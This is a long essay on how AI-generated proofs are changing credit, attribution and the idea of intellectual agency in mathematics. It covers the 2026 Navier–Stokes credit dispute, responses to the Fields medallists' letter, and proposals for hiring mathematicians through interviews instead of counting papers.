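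Hadari and Koberda examine that feeling by imagining two papers that are identical word for word, one written by a person without any AI (an "AI-vegan" paper, in their phrase) and the other generated by an AI. A reader can learn exactly as much from either, so why should it matter where they came from?

Hadari and Koberda distinguish the internal goods that mathematics exists to produce, such as knowledge and the spread of understanding, from the external goods of prestige, influence and money. They argue that a paper's origin need not affect the internal goods it provides. They think part of the unease is social, because mathematicians use credit to connect internal goods with external ones, and an AI-generated paper disturbs that connection.

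They also warn against assuming that nobody understands an AI-generated paper. A person can study an AI's proof closely and explain it well. People can also produce correct papers by mechanical manipulation, hardly thinking about what the results mean, so even before AI a paper was only conventional evidence of thought. Readers used to presume that an author had engaged deeply with the material, and although they can't presume this when AI generated the paper, they can't rule it out.

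The example makes a good case for valuing the two theorems equally, as Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to do, but it does not show that a reader should draw the same conclusions about the two authors. The person who wrote the first paper probably knows which approaches failed and can use the method on another problem. Hadari and Koberda themselves observe that mathematicians often make discoveries and change their definitions while they write. Someone who only checked the AI's paper line by line may have missed that part of the work. So a committee that wants to know what a candidate understands still has a reason to care how the candidate's papers were written.

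### A construction that anyone could have obtained

Zibrowius's colleague hurried to publish a construction that an AI model had supplied. If anyone could have got the same answer from the model, publishing first showed mainly that the colleague had asked early. Choosing a good question may deserve some credit, but much less than inventing the construction.

Yet the colleague hurried for that reason. The discoverer of a construction that takes a year to find is probably safe for a few months, but has to publish at once if a rival can get it in an afternoon. Tasmin could count on a listener needing months to write up a shared strategy, and LLMs can remove most of that delay. Mint reported that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, thought their results were less important than the fact that one mathematician and an LLM could now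 do such work in a month.

The anecdote concerns one person, and Zibrowius tells it second-hand. The colleague may have been wrong about the danger, since LLMs do not always give the same answer and few people may have thought to ask that question. But it is easy to see why mathematicians who believe that priority means less than it used to would still race for it, as long as hiring committees go on counting papers. AI can thus intensify competition for credit even while making credit less informative.

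### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, mathematicians cared most about ownership of theorems where machines had done most of the work, which is the opposite of what we should expect if AI were already weakening ownership.

Both sides were looking for a flow that breaks down under a smooth external force, which the official statement of the Millennium problem allows. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had already developed a closely related strategy, as the European Mathematical Society stressed, and OpenAI's paper cites them. Buckmaster and Alpöge used several AI tools in their search, including Claude and Codex. Alpöge worked for Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. By early September, the two had a breakdown result with an external force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They announced their results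 about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, according to Quanta Magazine.

Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* describes two proposals that Buckmaster, in a public statement, said OpenAI made to him before the announcements. He and Alpöge could publish their partial result and OpenAI would release its full solution the next day, or Buckmaster could write a paper on the full solution, crediting OpenAI's model and leaving out Alpöge. He declined both. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) adds his allegation that when he threatened to make the conversations public, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck denied asking for Alpöge to be removed.

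Buckmaster also worried about the drafts that he and Alpöge had been entering into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether OpenAI's model had access to them or had trained on them. He said OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. But two weeks later he told NPR that circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI had known far more about their work than it admitted, though he said he might mean the AI agents.

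OpenAI gave a different account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set their new model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question with no external force in about 50 hours, which persuaded the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The agents found a proof of that on 5 September. OpenAI said it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge only after verifying the proof in Lean. It believed the two had also solved Navier–Stokes and offered a joint announcement that would recognize their priority, but then learned that their result was about Euler. It acknowledged their priority on the forced Euler problem.

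The company denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It conceded that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it said this was unlikely. The following evening it gave the *New York Times* a more strongly worded statement, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*.

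The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's drafts. OpenAI wrote that the proofs differ significantly. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Euler proof used quite different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. The similarity is suggestive but does not prove copying, because both sides could build on the work of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour did influence what OpenAI chose to work on and when, by the company's own account.

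One detail of Buckmaster's account, if true, supports Etingof and Gerovitch. He says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper about a proof that he had neither found nor seen. That credit could still have brought him recognition, but readers would have learned almost nothing from it about his work.

The dispute also shows the harm that competition for priority can do. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's haste had forced him to publish before his papers were ready, and he described one of them as "AI slop" when he released it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, thought the episode could have shown the power of collaboration between people and AI, but that human decisions had turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle".

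But mathematicians who needed jobs were no longer the only competitors. OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize and that it had published the result to report on its models' progress. A company that wants to demonstrate a model has its own reason to be first, which universities can't change by hiring differently. So even if mathematicians gave up much of their ownership culture, companies might still race them for theorems.

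### The Fields medallists on attribution

In their statement of 11 September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the 25 Fields medallists objected to AI companies using open problems to measure their models. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing answers could destroy the conditions that new ideas need. Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Tao regretted that there was no time for a longer consultation before the statement came out, according to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*.

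Mint quotes the medallists' complaint that companies often announce solutions in a rush, which leaves no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite the earlier work behind them. The medallists said that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

A citation rewards the person it names, but it also tells readers where an idea came from, and so where they can find it explained more fully or used on an easier problem. The link to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng helps anyone trying to understand a 166-page proof that mathematicians find almost unreadable, and those readers would need it even if hiring committees ignored citations.

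More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September. Timothy Gowers did not sign, although he agreed with much of it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explained that some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to understand. He thought it good that mathematics had both kinds and did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

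M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, thought the medallists had blamed the wrong people. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Doğan points out that universities judge postdocs by their publication lists and that departments count papers and citations. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to call for a different reward system, which is what Etingof and Gerovitch propose.

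Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, would let the prestige of being first disappear. He compares hard theorems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great effort and large rewards. Satellite navigation has made the problem trivial, and he says nobody mourns the lost difficulty. The comparison works better for the reward than for attribution, because a mathematician who wants to extend a proof often needs to know whose ideas it uses, while a navigator doesn't need to know who solved the longitude problem.

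### Can egos retreat without harming attribution?

Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematics may be better off when egos matter less. András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, agrees that mathematicians have often behaved badly but does not conclude that credit matters less. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he rejects the view, common after the Navier–Stokes announcement, that mathematics is an open community where people rarely steal ideas and suffer for it when they do. He says the history of mathematics is full of stolen ideas, and he always thinks twice before discussing an unfinished project.

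Some people take an idea deliberately, while others forget a conversation and later "rediscover" what they heard in it. Juhász compares the second case to an LLM that has the conversation in its training data, but does not claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes. The comparison is useful because it describes a failure of attribution that involves no ego or dishonesty. Someone who asks an LLM for a proof can publish another person's method without knowing it.

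Juhász therefore wants to separate the debate about competition from questions about attributing ideas and respecting confidences. Etingof and Gerovitch's hope for less conflict is mainly about competition. Departments could stop rewarding speed and still expect authors to search for earlier work, name the people whose ideas they used and keep private drafts private. Koberda similarly supports disclosure but denies that solved problems can remain a sufficient basis for prestige. All of these duties take more effort with LLMs, which can produce a fluent proof without any record of its sources.

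The harm from giving up credit also depends on a person's position. A tenured professor who stops caring about priority loses some prestige, but a doctoral student whose unpublished idea appears in somebody else's paper without acknowledgement may miss out on a job, at least until hiring committees find another way to recognize what the student can do.

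## What is intellectual agency?

For Etingof and Gerovitch, intellectual agency is roughly what a mathematician can do, rather than which theorems carry the mathematician's name. In their summary, it requires broad and deep knowledge, a real understanding of mathematics and how its parts connect, good judgment, a vision of one's own, and skill in communicating. The abstract of their long text adds stewardship of a shared mathematical culture, which means looking after that culture and passing it on. This addition matters because stewardship is something a mathematician does for others, beyond having the personal abilities listed in the summary.

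Neither list explains how the components depend on each other. Koberda gives a fuller account in his September 2026 essay on graduate training, written a few weeks before "Mathematics of the Future".

### From independent researcher to intellectual agent

Koberda proposes the "intellectual agent" as a better ideal than the independent researcher. Many mathematicians would say that a PhD trains people to be independent, meaning that they can find worthwhile open problems, solve them and write up the results with little more than a library, typesetting software and perhaps an internet connection. Koberda thinks this picture was always misleading, because new researchers start from definitions that generations of predecessors refined, usually enter the field through an adviser, and rely on colleagues and referees to correct mistakes. His list of what an intellectual agent does roughly matches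 the components that Etingof and Gerovitch name.

| Etingof and Gerovitch | Koberda |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enough technical proficiency to recognize a field's structures, difficulties and possibilities |
| Understanding | Recognizing what one does and does not understand, combining ideas, relating new results to older ones |
| Judgment | Assessing whether an approach is feasible, spotting incorrect arguments, rejecting bad suggestions from people and machines, knowing when to ask an expert |
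| Vision | Deciding which directions are interesting and which problems are worth pursuing, posing follow-up problems |
| Communication | Explaining the work and defending the choices behind it |
| Stewardship | Teaching, mentoring, correcting, remembering, and helping to decide what deserves attention |

Koberda treats technical proficiency as a precondition for the rest, because someone who knows little of a field cannot tell whether an obstacle in a proof is conceptual or merely technical, or whether a generalization is natural or artificial. By proficiency he doesn't mean virtuosity or the ability to carry out every hard argument unaided. He adds that almost anyone can get a sophisticated argument out of an AI model, but finding a subtle mistake in it may take years of training.

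Formalization weakens the last of these reasons, since Lean catches invalid steps no matter how little the user knows. It doesn't affect the others, because a mathematician still needs technical knowledge to get usable ideas out of a certified proof.

For the same reason, Koberda describes agency as "mathematical judgment exercised from within mathematics" rather than a managerial skill. OpenAI's researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes after other agents had settled a related problem. This was good management, and it was also an exercise of agency if the researchers acted on their own understanding of how the two problems are connected. A competent manager who knew no mathematics could have made the same decision just by seeing that one group of agents was succeeding.

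### Mathematical judgment

In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, David Glickenstein (2026) of the University of Arizona puts a narrower concept, mathematical judgment, at the centre of graduate education. Glickenstein defines it as the capacity to evaluate mathematics, including claims, definitions, proofs, analogies, computations and the output of tools. The paper separates "local content mastery", command of the material in one course or research area, from "disciplinary mathematical formation", the habits of defining, proving, checking and explaining that a mathematician takes from one field to another. Judgment belongs mostly to disciplinary formation, but exercising it requires some content mastery.

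One of Glickenstein's sample exam questions shows what this involves. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if its values approach a limit at each point, and uniformly if they do so at a common rate everywhere. In the question, a student claims that pointwise convergence, together with convergence of the integrals, implies uniform convergence. The functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 refute this. They converge to 0 at every x below 1 and to 1 at x = 1, and their integrals, 1/(n + 1), converge to 0, which is the integral of the limit. But for every n, xⁿ is above 1/2 at some x just below 1, so the convergence is not uniform.

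The student must then give a true theorem close to the false claim. Dini's theorem is a good candidate. If continuous functions on a closed, bounded interval decrease with n at every point, and their limit is also continuous, then they converge uniformly. The functions xⁿ satisfy every condition except continuity of the limit, which jumps at x = 1. A student who sees this can repair the claim as well as reject it. In Glickenstein's rubric, repair is a separate skill, and being able to say only that something is wrong is weak evidence of judgment.

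Koberda thinks judgment is central to agency, but that agency also includes choosing questions, directing a research programme and taking part responsibly in the mathematical community. The boundary between judgment and the rest of agency is less sharp than he suggests, because Glickenstein's definition covers the evaluation of research directions, and the paper's learning goals include formulating questions. Still, evaluating research differs from initiating it. A referee who judged other people's work well for decades without starting any research would have excellent judgment but use only part of what Koberda calls agency.

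"Judgment" has a second meaning in this debate. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, uses it to mean the ability to tell a correct but boring result from one that could change how mathematicians think. An AI model might prove that the square of a number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of a number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on forever. Every result would be valid, but all would rest on one elementary idea. A person can be good at finding errors and poor at recognizing significance, or the reverse. Agency requires both abilities, and one may be harder for machines than the other.

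### Originality and help

Agency differs from originality in that it belongs to a person rather than to a piece of work. Zibrowius's colleague published an original construction that an AI model had supplied, which is little evidence of the colleague's own agency. Tartaglia was only the second person to find his rule for cubic equations, but he worked it out himself. Originality is still useful evidence of agency if it came from the author. Etingof and Gerovitch broaden the meaning of originality, writing that a thesis need not contain the first proof of anything because its originality can lie in ideas, methods, questions, connections or synthesis.

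Koberda also distinguishes intellectual agency from working without help, stating that it "is independent of reliance on machines". A person can have plenty of it while relying heavily on AI, and someone who works alone may have little. But he also expects mathematicians to be able to detect nonsense and to reconstruct the details of an argument when necessary, and he wants doctoral students to defend their mathematics without a machine doing it for them. So agency doesn't require mathematicians to work unaided habitually, but they must be able to do so to a considerable extent. Koberda doesn't specify that extent and expects it to vary between fields and career stages.

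The same qualification appears in *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a conversation between Koberda and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University. Koberda proposes that people must remain "independent intellectual agents" who can think well enough for themselves to understand and evaluate what AI produces, but adds that this does not mean they must manage without it.

### Four mathematicians

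By Koberda's account, mathematicians who leave most of the proving to AI still have intellectual agency if they choose the questions and can rebuild every proof without the model. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that writing out an argument is an irreplaceable step toward understanding it and builds mental structures that mathematicians need later. The objection is serious for mathematicians who have only read and approved a machine's paper, but much weaker for those who can rebuild the proof, since rebuilding it takes most of the thinking that writing it would have.

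Koberda and Glickenstein wrote their own essays in a somewhat similar way. Koberda used ChatGPT to get adversarial readings and to sharpen many of his arguments. Glickenstein used a language model to organize the argument and draft prose, then checked the citations, revised the text and took responsibility for it.

Suppose somebody prompts a model, gets a stack of papers solving well-known problems, and cannot explain them. Kontorovich asks why a department would want this person, since anybody else can do the same. The papers may still be valuable to mathematics, but they do not distinguish the person who obtained them. The case is harder if the prompter has a knack for good questions. Choosing questions is part of agency, but without technical knowledge the prompter cannot tell whether an answer settles the question or why it was worth asking, so on Koberda's account the knack is not enough.

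A strong solver who works only on assigned problems has the opposite profile. This person has technical skill and plenty of judgment about proofs, but leaves the choice and interpretation of problems to others. Koberda has such people in mind when he writes that a researcher can work largely alone and do technically strong work while exercising relatively little agency. This seems a little harsh, because a solver decides which approach to try and when to give it up, and both decisions are on Koberda's own list. It is better to say that the solver exercises agency in working on a problem, but not in choosing or interpreting it.

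The solver's case also shows how far the new standard departs from the old one. Under ownership culture, this mathematician could win the highest honours, especially for proving a famous conjecture, which is almost by definition someone else's question. Gowers defended such problem solvers when he declined to sign the Fields medallists' letter, and he could defend them here too.

An expositor who proves nothing new can have a great deal of agency. Explaining a difficult theory well requires deciding which ideas are central, finding examples, and sometimes reorganizing the subject. Koberda wants the profession to ask its members what they have "helped the mathematical community understand", and a good expositor can answer that well. But he thinks a PhD thesis should ordinarily contain a substantive mathematical contribution, with proved propositions an important part of it. Etingof and Gerovitch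 would relax that requirement further. A person who merely paraphrases known proofs has little agency by either standard, and a polished AI-generated survey would be no better evidence of agency than an AI-generated theorem.

### Knowledge, understanding, making sense, figuring out

The four cases differ partly in what each person contributes, and Hadari and Koberda offer terms for describing these contributions. They begin with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as having five parts: a language L, a set of accepted statements S, accepted forms of reasoning R, questions considered important Q, and the community's standards and aims M. Proving a theorem enlarges S. Kitcher thought that mathematics progresses when the whole practice changes. Hadari and Koberda distinguish four activities that bring about this change.

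*Knowledge* is the body of results available to mathematicians, with the arguments and evidence that support them. It corresponds to S, supported by R. When the two Lean organizations certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians gained knowledge in this sense, because they could publicly state their grounds for accepting it. They still had to explain why the argument works and which of its ideas matter.

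*Understanding* is a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together, clear enough that a person can question those ideas usefully. It can be limited to a small area, or even to a formal system with arbitrary rules and no connection to anything else.

*Making sense* goes further. It means fitting whole theories into the rest of mathematics, which may itself have to change. After Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered hyperbolic geometry, where a line has many parallels through a given point, mathematicians had to revise their idea of what a geometry is to accommodate it. This kind of work changes L, Q and sometimes M, and it can take a community decades.

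*Figuring out* means finding the concepts, language or questions that turn a confused situation into one people can investigate. Hadari and Koberda's best example is the seventeen-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which started a research programme that has since filled thousands of pages. Most possible propositions would interest hardly anyone, so picking out the few fruitful ones takes imagination.

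In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), who works on the mathematics of black holes, gives a comparison that fits this scheme. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve polynomial equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois later connected whether a particular equation can be solved this way to the symmetries of its solutions. Abel's result added to knowledge, but Galois's concept also transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

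Hadari and Koberda call the four activities indispensable to mathematics as a whole, without saying that each mathematician must excel at all of them. Agency plainly requires understanding, which in turn requires knowledge. It also requires making sense on a personal scale, because Koberda expects an agent to relate new results to old ones. A modest form of figuring out, such as turning a vague puzzle into a precise question, is probably enough, since hardly anyone would have agency if it required figuring out on Langlands's scale. By this measure, the prompter who cannot explain the papers adds only to knowledge, the solver of assigned problems has knowledge and understanding, and the expositor is strongest in understanding and making sense.

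### What if AI has all of these capacities?

AI's abilities may extend beyond knowledge. According to Klainerman, Tsimerman predicted at the July congress in Philadelphia that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as at finding proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may come to pose and rank questions better than people do.

Gangloff (2026), *What makes a theorem interesting?*, provides some evidence about judgment of significance. It tested whether a computer could predict which theorems contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, mark as a file's main results. A simple statistical model used measurable features such as the length of the statement and how much earlier mathematics the proof builds on. It ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same subfield in 78% of pairs,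 where guessing would give 50%. A fairly small language model that saw only the statements reached 76%, and the two methods together reached 81%. Adding how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the statistical model, so most of what made these theorems stand out was visible as soon as someone had proved them.

Gangloff also found that the groups who single out theorems largely agree. A single set of weights on the features retained between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for the file authors, the compilers of theorem lists, and the community that gives theorems names. Individual authors have stable tastes, but their differences are small compared with what they all share. If much of mathematical taste is shared and partly predictable from a theorem's form, mathematicians can't safely assume that it will resist automation.

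The experiment is limited because predicting which finished theorems people value is easier than deciding what to study before any theorem exists. Gangloff writes that models do not yet explore mathematics in that open-ended way. Models may also find mathematics interesting for different reasons than people do. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared language models with International Mathematical Olympiad competitors and with people who had studied mathematics at college. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but they failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons only weakly matched those that people chose. The study tested models from 2025, so its results may not hold for newer ones.

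Klainerman rejects Tsimerman's prediction outright. He argues that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that first produced a new concept, and that they improve by pursuing objectives that people set. He asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. The argument about finished texts would also imply that models can't learn to find proofs, since published proofs leave out most of the search behind them, but models have learned to do so. His point about objectives is harder to answer. Hadari and Koberda observe that the manuscripts OpenAI released in October greatly enlarged S without comparably visible changes to L, Q or M, and they repeat the critics' question, "Where are the conjectures?" But they see no reason why AI's powers must stop there, and they note that some mathematicians already find a chatbot's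 explanation of a paper better than its author's.

Koberda's defence of agency does not depend on who is right about this. He grants that AI may eventually perform every part of it better than people, but says that "a capacity need not be uniquely human for its human exercise to be valuable." Parents still want their children to reason well even though other people reason better. He argues that if human expertise, a living mathematical culture and what he calls epistemic self-government are worth preserving, people must go on exercising these capacities. Epistemic self-government means that people can examine and criticize the systems they rely on for knowledge, and overrule them if necessary.

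Hadari and Koberda admit that they know of no way to prove the intrinsic value of human self-government without already relying on values. They instead base their defense of human participation in mathematics on three commitments: human flourishing is an end in itself, taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, and people now living owe future generations the conditions for developing their own abilities. They conclude that anyone who wants to take part in intellectual life should have a meaningful opportunity to do so.

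Many readers will accept all three commitments, but none of them is specifically about mathematics. In his conversation with Kontorovich, Koberda himself asks why people should seek fulfilment in a subject whose training is often unpleasant and sometimes a waste of time, if AI has already mastered every intellectual path. Kontorovich replies that he takes it as an axiom that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think deeply and clearly, and cites Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid to learn what it means to demonstrate something. One lawyer's recollection is weak evidence for a claim that psychologists could test. The commitments therefore give stronger reasons to preserve some kind of serious intellectual work than to preserve mathematics in particular.

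Koberda's reply also combines two kinds of value, one of which could exist without the other. Learning, teaching and thinking about mathematics can enrich a person's life however far ahead the machines are. Self-government requires more, because people can overrule a system only if they can follow what it does. Hadari and Koberda consider an extreme future in which no human can understand frontier mathematics, even with a superintelligent AI to explain it. Mathematicians could still exercise agency over all the mathematics they could understand, but they could no longer use that agency to check the machines at the frontier.

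## Can departments hire by talking to candidates instead of counting papers?

A department that wants to hire mathematicians for their agency needs a way to observe it. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that hiring "rely far more on direct mathematical interaction", meaning talks, interviews and sustained conversation. Recommendation letters would remain important, but their writers should have had substantial personal contact with the candidate. Etingof and Gerovitch also propose that if one candidate proved a theorem with heavy AI help and another proved one without any, the committee should value the two theorems equally.

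In the abstract of their long text, Etingof and Gerovitch object only to treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability, so committees would still read them. Committees already do more than count papers, since by Bessis's account the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. The proposal would change hiring most for first research posts, because American departments often hire postdocs on written materials alone, whereas they usually invite the finalists for an assistant professorship to visit, give a talk and meet the faculty. A guide on Harvard's mathematics site by someone who had just become a postdoc, *postdoc application advice*, has sections on letters, research statements and networking but none on interviews.

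### Valuing theorems equally

A committee can respect both theorems equally and look elsewhere for evidence about the two candidates. In his conversation with Koberda, Kontorovich says that a written argument may be as valuable to mathematics as ever while its value as evidence about the named author has changed. Etingof and Gerovitch need this distinction because the rule about results otherwise seems to conflict with the reason for the reform. If a theorem no longer shows much about its author, a committee might see no reason to value it at all.

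This removes the contradiction, but the rule then has little effect on hiring. A department that hires a mathematician gains that person's future research and teaching. The person's past theorems are already public, so they matter to a committee mainly as evidence of what the person can do. Two equally good theorems can differ as evidence, like the two identical papers that Hadari and Koberda imagined.

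A better defence of the rule is that committees can rarely check whether a candidate used AI, so a penalty would fall mainly on those who admit it. Equal treatment removes that reason for hiding AI use. It also lets interviewers ask openly what the model suggested, which suggestions the candidate rejected, and how the candidate checked the rest. On this reading, a committee ignores how a theorem was produced when it judges the theorem but asks about it when it judges the person, which is a sensible way to "assess mathematicians".

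Journals seem to be adopting the first half of this practice. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) reports an emerging consensus from several editorial boards that journals should judge mainly the quality of the mathematics, whatever AI contributed to it. Baker agrees, but points out that somebody still has to decide how to evaluate scholarship, and asks whether that will fall to hiring, tenure or prize committees. Publication in a leading journal would then be evidence of the theorem's quality but not of its author's ability. If hiring committees also ignored AI's contribution and held no serious interviews, nobody would assess that ability.

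### How many conversations can a committee hold?

As an invented example, suppose 400 people apply for one post. For a serious conversation, three members of the department each spend two hours reading a candidate's work and two hours talking with the candidate. That takes 12 hours of staff time per candidate and 4,800 hours for everyone, or more than two and a half years of one person's full-time work. Talking to twenty candidates takes 240 hours, which is heavy but possible. The committee must therefore reject the other 380 before talking to them, based only on their papers, letters and statements.

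The earlier example of outstanding papers shows how this affects the shortlist. Suppose again that 80 of the 400 applicants, or one in five, are strong researchers. Before LLMs, 40 strong applicants and about 6 others had an outstanding paper, so a shortlist of 20 drawn at random from this group would contain about 17 strong researchers. With LLMs, 48 strong applicants and 128 others have one, so a shortlist drawn the same way would contain 5 or 6. That is still enough to fill one post well, provided that the interviews can identify them, whereas before LLMs almost any finalist would have been a good choice.

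A short conversation with candidates before shortlisting would help. Kontorovich says that internalizing a deep piece of mathematics usually takes three to five years of hard work, but that three to five minutes of a job talk are enough to discover that somebody has not done it. *The 3 minute postdoc interview* describes a similar experience of a recruiter working between chemistry and AI. Many applicants had CVs that matched the advertised requirement of demonstrated experience in AI, but many of them could not explain the basics of what they claimed to have done.

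In the invented example, two members of the department could talk for 15 minutes with each of the 176 applicants who have an outstanding paper, which would take 88 hours of staff time. If nine in ten of the strong applicants pass and only one in five of the others do, about 43 strong applicants and 26 others remain, and a random shortlist of 20 would now contain 12 or 13 strong researchers. Assuming that only one in five of the others pass is optimistic, because someone could study an AI's proof closely enough to explain it for 15 minutes and still be unable to start a project of their own. A short conversation can identify applicants who don't understand their papers, but it is a poor way to rank those who do.

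Recommendation letters save a hiring committee more time than any screening call. An adviser who has met a student every week for five years has already had the long conversations that a committee has no time for, and can describe them in one letter to every department where the student applies. This is probably why Etingof and Gerovitch would keep letters in hiring and insist on personal contact. But advisers want their students to get jobs, and a committee is more likely to know and trust a famous adviser than an obscure one. A gifted student in a remote department may have nobody to write a letter that a committee would trust.

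### What research on hiring has found

Psychologists judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores are useless as predictors, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of this research. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives lower estimates of the correlation for most of the methods relevant here.

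| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | About 90% of settings exceed | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Reference check | 0.26 | – | – | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |

The last column converts the latest available correlation, r, into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants performs better. Choosing between them by coin toss would give 50%. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assuming that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution.

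The estimates fell mostly because the revision reduced a statistical correction. Employers reject low scorers, so the people they hire differ less from each other than the applicants did, which makes a hiring method look less predictive than it is. Earlier reviewers raised their estimates to correct for this, but they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing employees, for whom it is usually much too large. About 80% of the research is on existing employees. Other psychologists dispute parts of the revision, chiefly the lower figure for tests of general mental ability.

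In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on an agreed scale. An unstructured interview is a free conversation. Its correlation with performance is less than half that of a structured interview, and in some settings it doesn't predict performance at all. This is a problem for Etingof and Gerovitch, because "sustained conversation" sounds much more like an unstructured interview.

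A committee could ask every candidate the same kinds of question, though it cannot put identical technical questions to a number theorist and an analyst. Each candidate might choose one theorem from their own work, give the simplest example that shows why it is interesting, explain what fails without one of its hypotheses, describe an approach that did not work, and say what they would study next. The committee would learn little if nobody could follow up an interesting answer, so interviewers could ask whatever further questions they liked, provided that each scored every candidate on the same points before comparing notes.

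The research also supports hiring methods that resemble the job. Sackett and colleagues conclude that tests of specific skills and knowledge tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits such as personality. A job talk is a reasonable sample of a mathematician's teaching and exposition, and a discussion of an unfamiliar problem is a sample of how they do research with others. Both matter more now that a paper is weaker evidence of its author's ability.

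These figures are averages over many occupations, so the exact values probably do not carry over to mathematicians. Interviewers who meet 20 finalists with similar records should expect lower correlations than the table gives, because the statisticians tried to correct its figures for this kind of narrow range. An academic letter may run to several pages and come from one of the few people who can follow the candidate's work, which should make it more informative than a former employer's reference, but nearly all such letters are full of praise.

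Performance is even harder to define. If researchers tested the new way of hiring by counting the theorems that the people hired later proved, they would be using the standard Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to abandon. Structured interviews are more likely to keep their advantage in mathematics, because asking every candidate the same questions and scoring the answers on the same scale makes candidates easier to compare in any occupation.

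### Taste and patronage

Koberda wants the profession to reward judgment and agency, but he warns that they are "far less legible than theorem counts" and easier to manipulate. Anyone with enough training can check whether a candidate has proved a theorem, but there is no such check for taste. Koberda fears that the reform would strengthen prestige hierarchies, patronage and cults of personality if senior mathematicians could simply declare whose work shows taste. Bessis credits the old code with restraining similar abuses.

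Koberda recommends four safeguards, which are dividing the evaluation among several people, using more than one kind of evidence, making standards transparent where possible, and attributing work carefully. In Koberda's view, no single adviser, institution or famous mathematician should become the judge of mathematical value. Research on hiring gives some support to the first two measures. Sackett and colleagues averaged the correlations for every combination of five common selection methods, from single methods to all five together, and got 0.47, which is higher than the correlation for any single method in the table.

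Adding judges reduces random error but not the biases they share. If each judge's score is off by about 10 points at random, the average of four independent scores is off by about 5. But if all four judges unconsciously give fluent speakers an extra 10 points, those candidates' average score is still 10 points too high. Former students of the same professor may share many such biases, so a committee gains more from judges with different backgrounds than from a larger number of similar judges.

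Koberda returned to the problem with Kontorovich in *The Dialectical Theorem*. They assume for the sake of argument that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and an AI can solve together, and ask what departments would then look for. Their answer, the Hiring Value Theorem, is that mathematicians will need to understand a lot of deep, difficult mathematics and communicate it, including in speech. The word "theorem" is partly a joke, and Koberda remarks that successive hiring seasons will confirm or refute it.

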